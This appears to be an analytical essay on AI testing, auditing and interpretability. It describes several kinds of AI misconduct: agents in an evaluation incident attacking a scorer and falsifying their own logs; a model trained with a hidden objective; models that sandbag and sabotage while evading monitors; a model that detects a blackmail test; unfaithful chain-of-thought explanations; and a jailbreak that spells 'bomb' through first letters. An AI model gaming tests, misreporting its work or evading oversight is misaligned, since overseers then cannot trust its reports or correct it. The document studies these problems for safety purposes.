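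Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigated an attack by AI agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces it partly to exercises that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible. Agents that could not solve their exercise looked for ways to fool the scorer, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. In their chains of thought, the agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but once it was under way, more than 90 per cent of those active on the message board joined in.

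The failure of containment also made the test less reliable as a measurement. METR learns more from six runs of a task than from one because each run is a separate attempt. At OpenAI, agents shared what they had learned, and some risked failing their own exercise to get information for the others. Testers could no longer infer from a success what one agent could do alone, and an agent that failed might have done so because it was helping the others.

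The records were also less reliable. Some agents tried to falsify the logs of their own actions because they wrongly expected the scorer to read them. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7 per cent of the logs they evaluated. Boulton and Watt could lock their stroke counter in a box that the engine could not open, but these agents could alter part of the evidence about themselves. They apparently did not try to falsify their reasoning text, which gave the investigators another source.

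Only a small minority of OpenAI's agents used the message board, so the incident is poor evidence of how a typical agent behaves. It is much better evidence about the test environment, which had to contain every agent.

### A certificate for a black box

These problems make it tempting to replace judgment with a number that an authority can check. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a two-stage certificate. A regulator first decides in public how often a system may fail and under what range of conditions. The developer must then use sampling, which doesn't require looking inside the system, to show that the true failure rate is no higher.

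For a car's emergency brake, the procedure would run as follows:

1. The developer collects images in which the system correctly recognises a pedestrian.
2. For each image, a program makes many slightly altered copies, with glare, scratches on the lens or electronic noise.
3. It records how confident the system is in the wrong answer each time, and checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they do, it can calculate how often the wrong answer would win, even if that never happened in the sample.
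4. It averages the results over all the images and adds a margin for the chance that the sample was lucky.

This method helps by separating two questions that people often confuse. The public should decide how many missed pedestrians are acceptable, and engineers should determine whether the brake meets that standard. Levy and Perl use the braking example only as an illustration. They did not test a real brake, and they say a full validation would require one.

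Their target of one failure in a billion hours is also out of reach with the margin they propose. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, under which the chance that the true average exceeds the measured one by more than m is at most e^(−2nm²), where n is the number of images. For 99 per cent confidence, n has to be about 4.6 ÷ 2m². If m is one in a billion, the developer needs 2.3 billion billion images, even if the measured failure rate is zero. The calculation for failure-free software tests gives 4.6 billion trials, which is already impractical. With a million images, the margin is about 0.15 per cent, more than a million times too large. The measured rate is also per image, while the target is per hour, and a camera may take 100,000 images in an hour.

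The method has estimated less extreme rates well. On small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, its results came within 1 per cent of exact calculations. On a language model with typing errors in its input, it estimated 94.44 per cent, and the true figure was 94.61. But the scores in such language tests often fail the check for a bell curve, and in those cases the formal guarantee does not apply. An error of 0.17 percentage points is also far larger than a limit of one in a billion.

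Like a failure-free software test, the certificate holds only while the system stays the same and its use resembles the sample. It covers random disturbances but not deliberate attacks, and the sample can miss a narrow, dangerous weakness. These conditions are hard to meet even for a brake. They are harder to meet for a language model, because people use it for purposes that nobody listed in advance, some of them try to make it misbehave, and an agent's own actions change what it sees next. A certificate could still be worthwhile for a narrow job, such as sorting insurance forms, where somebody can describe the inputs and count the mistakes.

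### The 737 MAX and audits of whole systems

Levy and Perl take aviation as their model and repeat a claim, from a 2011 source, that no airliner has ever crashed because of a failure in software certified under the industry's main standard. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. The claim may still be literally true, because the software did what its specification required, but the specification was dangerous. David Parnas's critics at Darlington had warned that a specification could be dangerous.

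Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, blame the Boeing crashes on failures to examine the whole system. Boeing had updated the control software without adequately reviewing how it fitted into the aircraft, and pilots lacked training in how to counter its errors. A test of the software alone could have found no faults. Davis and colleagues think AI testing has the same gap, and cite a count that found more than 57 per cent of measures for responsible AI examined the model, while only 3 per cent examined the full system.

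The comparison suits language models. A hospital that buys a medical chatbot depends on the model, the records it can read, the instructions it receives and the nurse who has to notice a bad answer. The Hugging Face incident also had several causes within one system, including the models, impossible exercises and weak isolation. But having an audit is not enough, since the aviation industry had dedicated audits of how components fit together and still let the 737 MAX through.

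Testing the whole system requires access that outsiders rarely have. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that independent experts examine the companies that build the most capable models, including their security, internal use of models and how they make safety decisions. It defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which it describes as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The two upper levels are not yet feasible, and the paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

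Some of the proposal's details address weaknesses that steamboat inspection also had. Standard terms would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and auditors would have to disclose their financial ties. An audit would expire once its assumptions no longer held, because a model can change within days. Insurers once had a reason to inspect boilers well because they paid for the damage from explosions, and the proposal also recommends that governments clarify who insures AI risks. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would probably gain from more auditing. Their argument should be checked for that reason, though the case for outside access does not depend on who makes it.

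### Promises, duties and access

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to bring independent evaluators into the company, and OpenAI promised something similar. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed a White House accord. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so the pledge is not legally binding.

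Under the European Union's AI Act, makers of high-risk systems must show that their systems meet the Act's requirements before selling them. But Levy and Perl cite legal scholars who find that companies largely certify themselves. The Union has also postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

Anthropic had begun to keep its promise by 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two tiers of evaluator with less access, the lower of which needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

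METR's reviews during 2026 show how much the terms can vary:

| Review | What METR could see | What the company could keep back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, its raw chain of thought and OpenAI's answers to questions | OpenAI had to approve the report and could legally block conclusions based on non-public information |
| Hugging Face incident, August | More than a thousand logs, over six days at OpenAI | Any non-public information |
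| AI's effect on Anthropic's research, August to October | Internal data and interviews with staff | Any non-public information |
| METR's team at Anthropic, from October | Tools and systems much like an employee's | Limited categories, such as customer data and some details of model design |

METR says that OpenAI's review of the Sol report did not change the report's conclusions. It also warns readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight. That warning is fair, because OpenAI could have stopped the evaluation.

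The third review relied partly on evidence that readers cannot see. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models at nearly twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and list what was missing. But the evidence allowed several interpretations, and readers cannot judge whether METR chose the right one, whereas readers of *Lean's Engine Reporter* could at least redo the arithmetic.

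Anthropic compares its arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that banks get whole teams with decades of established procedure. He says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He is probably right that six people will have to leave a lot unread. The arrangement also differs legally, since Anthropic invited METR, while a bank cannot remove its examiners.

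METR also wants outsiders to investigate failures that occur once a model is in use. The Decoder reports that METR has collected 44 cases in which agents did what their users did not want, escaped from a test or invented results. For the worst cases, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation, run the models involved and analyse the training data. The Hugging Face investigators had a narrower task, which did not include checking OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes.

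## Looking inside language models

A company that trains a language model can read or change any of its weights, the billions of numbers that training sets, but it cannot explain how the model does most of what it does. Anthropic writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that the strategies a model learns "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. So far it has explained some of a model's answers well, but it cannot show that a model has no dangerous habits.

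### Why the weights are not enough

A weight sets how strongly one number inside the network affects another. To choose the next word, the network repeatedly multiplies its numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes the results to the next layer. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can repeat the calculation exactly, but nothing in the calculation marks which numbers relate to grammar and which to medicine. The inspectors at Darlington had code that people had written for a purpose and a document that stated the purpose, but a trained network comes with neither.

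Looking at single neurons, the small units that each compute one number, doesn't help much, because most of them respond to several unrelated things. This is probably in part because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose a tiny network has four neurons and switches on two of them for each concept. Its six possible pairs can represent six concepts, but each neuron belongs to three pairs, so seeing that the first neuron is on leaves three possible concepts. Watching all four neurons isn't enough either if two concepts are present at once, because the pairs 1-2 and 3-4 switch on the same four neurons as the pairs 1-3 and 2-4.

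Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity that each stand for roughly one concept. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for them in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons using 30 million features, of which typically only a few hundred are active at any one word. To label a feature, they read the passages in which it is most active. If these are all about Texas, they call it a Texas feature.

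An attribution graph then traces how the features produced one word of one answer. Each point on the graph is an active feature, and each arrow shows how much one feature strengthens or weakens another. The researchers remove the weak links and group similar features. When the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph leads from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. Another arrow runs directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both a shortcut and two-step reasoning.

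### How a model added 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku can add two-digit numbers, and the graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths. One path estimates the size of the answer. Its features respond to adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and they lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path works out only the last digit. One of its features responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and it leads to a feature for sums ending in 5.

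The two paths give the answer only when combined. The rough estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, so the answer is 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. Possible answers with the right last digit are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be within five of the true sum.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. But the graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before and showed no sign of carrying. The mismatch can be explained without assuming the model lied, because training didn't require its explanations to match its methods. It learned to add because training rewarded correct answers, and it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written.

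A graph on its own is only a hypothesis, because it describes the imitation and not the model. The researchers test it by changing features in the real model. When they suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same and the last digit changed, as expected if separate paths produce them. This experiment is much like stopping one of the Turk's wheels to see whether the arm stops too, which its spectators could not do.

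The last-digit feature also turned up unexpectedly when the model was completing a citation to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. The correct year was 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model gave 1998 instead. This is good evidence that the feature handles last digits, since the citation wasn't written as a sum.

Other results fit less well. Suppressing the features for a second number ending in 9 produced 91, and the researchers have no clear explanation for the 1. In some experiments, they had to make a feature several times stronger than it ever normally gets before the answer changed. This shows that the feature can affect the answer, but it may play a smaller part when the model runs without interference.

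### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. One large gap is attention, the part of a network that moves information from one word to another. The graphs treat these movements as fixed, so they do not explain why the model drew information from one word and not another.

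The method is also slow. A practised researcher can usually understand a graph in an hour or two, and testing it takes longer. At one hour per word, a 300-word answer would take 300 hours, and if the estimate holds, about three-quarters of the graphs would be disappointing. Researchers therefore have to choose a few words to study and hope they are the important ones, whereas the inspectors at Darlington could cover every line of a program.

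Their medical example shows how a good graph could help a user. The researchers described to the model a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs on the right, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. The graph included features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt had not mentioned. When they suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem.

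A doctor could compare this reasoning with her own, but the case was a textbook one with an obvious diagnosis. In another case, a man had swollen ankles and was short of breath, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. The question was sensible, but the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model had arrived at it by sound reasoning. They warn that such graphs do not justify trusting a model's medical answers without an expert.

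### A model with a hidden objective

Researchers can better judge a method of inspection if they know what it should find, so in 2025 Marks and colleagues built a model with a secret. They trained it on invented documents about the biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit biases it had encountered only in the documents, such as a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem.

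Marks and colleagues tested whether teams of auditors could discover the model's objective. Teams had either black-box access or white-box access, which also let them examine the model's internals. This is a much harder test than a demonstration, because auditors who don't know the objective can fail to find it. The researchers could also check what the auditors missed, which nobody can do with certainty when auditing an ordinary model.

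Lindsey and colleagues later studied the same kind of model, already knowing its secret. They found a feature for the invented biases, and it was active for all 100 short questions and statements they laid out as a conversation with an assistant. Without that layout, it was active for only one of them, a request to write a poem. Training had apparently tied the biases to the role of assistant, whatever the subject.

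When asked about law schools, the model usually ended its answer by urging the user to vote or to call the emergency services if they saw a crime. Suppressing the bias features reduced the share of answers that mentioned the emergency number from 42 per cent to 6, and the share that mentioned voting from 56 per cent to zero.

The chocolate bias had a different source. When asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate" mostly because of ordinary cooking features that had nothing to do with reward models. Training seems to have created a direct habit alongside the general objective. An auditor who looked only for signs of a plan could miss such a habit, which can do as much harm as a plan.

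### Words the model has not written

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a quicker tool in July 2026, which they call the Jacobian lens. It produces a list of words that the model's internal state makes it more likely to write, either now or later. The researchers make a tiny change to the numbers in a middle layer, calculate how the final layer changes, and average the result over a thousand texts. Leaving out a scaling step, the scores for all the words in the vocabulary are

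scores = W × J × h,

where h is the list of numbers in the middle layer, J is the average effect on the final layer, and W is the model's own table for turning the final layer into words. The averaging matters because it separates the concepts a model could talk about from those that happen to affect the next word in one particular text.

In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers ask a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answers 8 without writing "spider", but "spider" appears in the lens partway through. When the researchers swap the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answers 6.

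For the model with the hidden objective, the lens often listed "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 words at the start of an answer, even when the question was to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared for a version of the model without the objective. But the researchers knew which two words to look for. An auditor without that knowledge would have seen them in a list with "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and had to guess that they mattered.

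A second experiment used a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, the lens often listed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" for this model, and essentially never for a normal one. But the words already appeared earlier in training, after the model had been trained on documents about cheating and before it had practised it. They could therefore serve as an early warning, but they do not prove that a model is cheating.

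The lens can also help detect evaluation awareness. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in an invented company where it could blackmail an executive, and it never did. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model wrote anything. When the researchers suppressed these patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Suppressing "fictional" may have affected more than the model's recognition of the test, but the result is a strong reason not to take the original good behaviour at face value. Volkswagen's regulators had no comparable way to switch off a car's test detection while leaving the rest of the car running.

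The lens misses a great deal. It can only list concepts that are a single unit of text in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection", a kind of attack, comes out as two separate words. It gives no grammar, so a reader who sees "user", "trick" and "model" in a list cannot tell who is tricking whom. Some lists make no sense. Anthropic found that the patterns the lens detects account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model named the wrong language for a Spanish passage but continued it in fluent Spanish. Well-practised skills apparently bypass these patterns, so the lens might also miss a well-practised bad habit.

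### What a clean inspection would prove

A company arguing that its model is safe needs to know what it means if an inspection finds nothing. Lindsey and colleagues thought their method had a significant chance of missing a dangerous computation. They wrote that finding no problem would justify only "a very modest update against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous".

Passing an audit could lower the chance that a model is dangerous only modestly. Suppose an auditor initially thinks a model has a 50 per cent chance of having a dangerous hidden goal, and her method finds such a goal a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. Out of 200 such models, 100 are dangerous and she catches 25. Of the 175 that pass, 75 are dangerous, so a model that passes still has a 43 per cent chance of being dangerous. If her method caught 90 per cent of hidden goals, that chance would be 9 per cent.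 Nobody has measured the real detection rate for a leading model, because that would require a collection of models with known, realistic dangerous goals.

Repeating the same inspection would not solve the problem. A method that cannot detect a certain kind of computation will miss it every time, just as Volkswagen's cars kept passing the same laboratory test. A positive finding is much more useful. An auditor can suppress a suspicious feature to see whether the model's behaviour changes, and one confirmed finding may be enough to stop a release.

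The warning is more credible because it comes from people who built the method and want it to succeed. But Anthropic also made the models, chose most of the examples and interpreted the results. It has published code for the lens, so outsiders can try it on models whose weights are public, but they cannot repeat the work on Claude without its permission.

### Reading the chain of thought

Reading a model's chain of thought is an easier way to look for trouble. Models do better on difficult tasks when they write out intermediate steps, so some of their reasoning has to pass through text that people can read. A second model can also read this text and flag problems, which takes far less work than making attribution graphs. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper describing this monitoring as valuable but "fragile", and that OpenAI says the monitoring has helped it reduce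 misbehaviour by its models.

The text a model writes only sometimes describes its real reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph matched its written steps. In another, it had to find the cosine of 23423 and wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had no calculator and the graph suggested that it had guessed.

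In the third example, the model had to find the same cosine and multiply it by five, and the user said he had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which, according to the graph, it had got by dividing 4 by 5. The true value, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755, so checking to one decimal place would not have revealed the error. The researchers then suggested different answers, and each time the model changed its working to reach the suggested one. This test required no access to the model's internals, though the researchers got the idea for it from the graph.

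A model could also leave out incriminating steps. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the more detailed model card, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

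OpenAI points out that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to hide. It found no sign of messages hidden in innocent text, and it considers Astra better behaved than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

However, the lower count may partly reflect weaker monitoring, because a model that is harder to monitor also receives fewer flags. If the monitors used to catch 80 per cent of bad actions and now catch 40 per cent, the number of flags will halve even if the model behaves as before. OpenAI's monitors read a model's actions as well as its reasoning, and actions are harder to disguise, so there was probably some real improvement, though the count alone is not enough to determine how much.

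Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that runs information through the same layers repeatedly. Some safety experts were worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the design further, until models did all their reasoning internally. They did not necessarily think the design had made Astra's own reasoning harder to follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods that do not depend on the chain of thought.

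### Does anyone need to look inside?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that validated reliability can justify relying on a system that nobody can explain. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) defends a detailed version of this idea called computational reliabilism. On this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives true outputs most of the time.

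For Durán, an algorithm must tend to be right over "an appropriate range of cases", including cases that have not come up yet, so a good track record is not enough. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) had listed four sources of evidence for the reliability of computer simulations: checking and validating the program, testing whether its results survive small changes, its history of successes and failures, and the knowledge of experts. Durán compares an algorithm to a microscope, which scientists trust because of the optics its makers used, the skill of the person looking through it and a community that can reject a bad observation.

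Durán's main example is a neural network from 2016 that sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals, with a reported accuracy of about 95 per cent. He argues that the score justified nothing, because a face is no evidence of a crime. He says looking inside the network would not have helped, since it would only have shown that the network measured things like the curve of the mouth.

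Durán is right that inspection cannot turn a bad idea into a good one, but it could have exposed a bad reason for the high score. If the network had relied on facial expressions or on how the pictures were taken, its makers would have had to explain why the two groups of photographs differed in that way. Durán acknowledges in a footnote that a supporter of explanation methods could make a similar reply.

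In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued, contrary to London, that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. These are models that a person can read directly, such as a score sheet that gives a patient two points for low blood pressure and one for being over 70. An attribution graph does not meet this standard because it is a separate, simplified account of a model that stays opaque.

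The two positions differ most in practice when the conditions of use change. Suppose a hospital has an opaque model that predicts which patients will need intensive care, and has checked it on thousands of past cases. In those cases, doctors ordered a certain blood test only when they were already worried, so the model learned to treat the order itself as a warning sign. Then the hospital starts giving everyone the test, and the model starts flagging healthy people.

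A reliabilist can correctly say that the old validation did not cover the new conditions and that the hospital needs more evidence. But hospitals change forms, suppliers and procedures all the time, and none can repeat a full validation after every change. Somebody has to judge which changes matter, which is hard without knowing which information the model uses. A nurse reading a score sheet could see the line "blood test ordered: 2 points" and object on the day the rule changed.

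If the hospital bought new blood-pressure monitors that read ten points too low, the score sheet would still be easy to read, but its totals would be wrong. Staff would notice only by comparing its predictions with what happened to patients, just as Cook's astronomer remeasured K1's rate wherever he could set up on shore. Rudin's advice makes some failures much easier to foresee, but people still have to keep checking performance.

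Neither position transfers easily to language models. Users bring them new tasks every day, so the appropriate range of cases is hard to state, let alone test. And no model that a person can read directly can also write programs or hold a conversation. A hospital could still apply part of Rudin's advice by having a language model pull facts from a patient's notes and leaving the decision to a score sheet. Staff could then check each fact against the notes.

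Interpretability can explain why a model's good behaviour fails in new conditions. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused when asked directly how to make a bomb. But when the user spelled out "bomb" with the first letters of four other words, the model wrote the word and started to answer before it refused. Lindsey and colleagues found that it had put the letters together without connecting them to the request for instructions, so the features for harmful requests stayed mostly inactive until it had begun its reply. When they switched on a feature for bomb-making as the model wrote the word, it could refuse at once. Testers could use this explanation to guess which other disguised requests might get through. But the researchers started from a known failure and did not show that their method could have discovered it.
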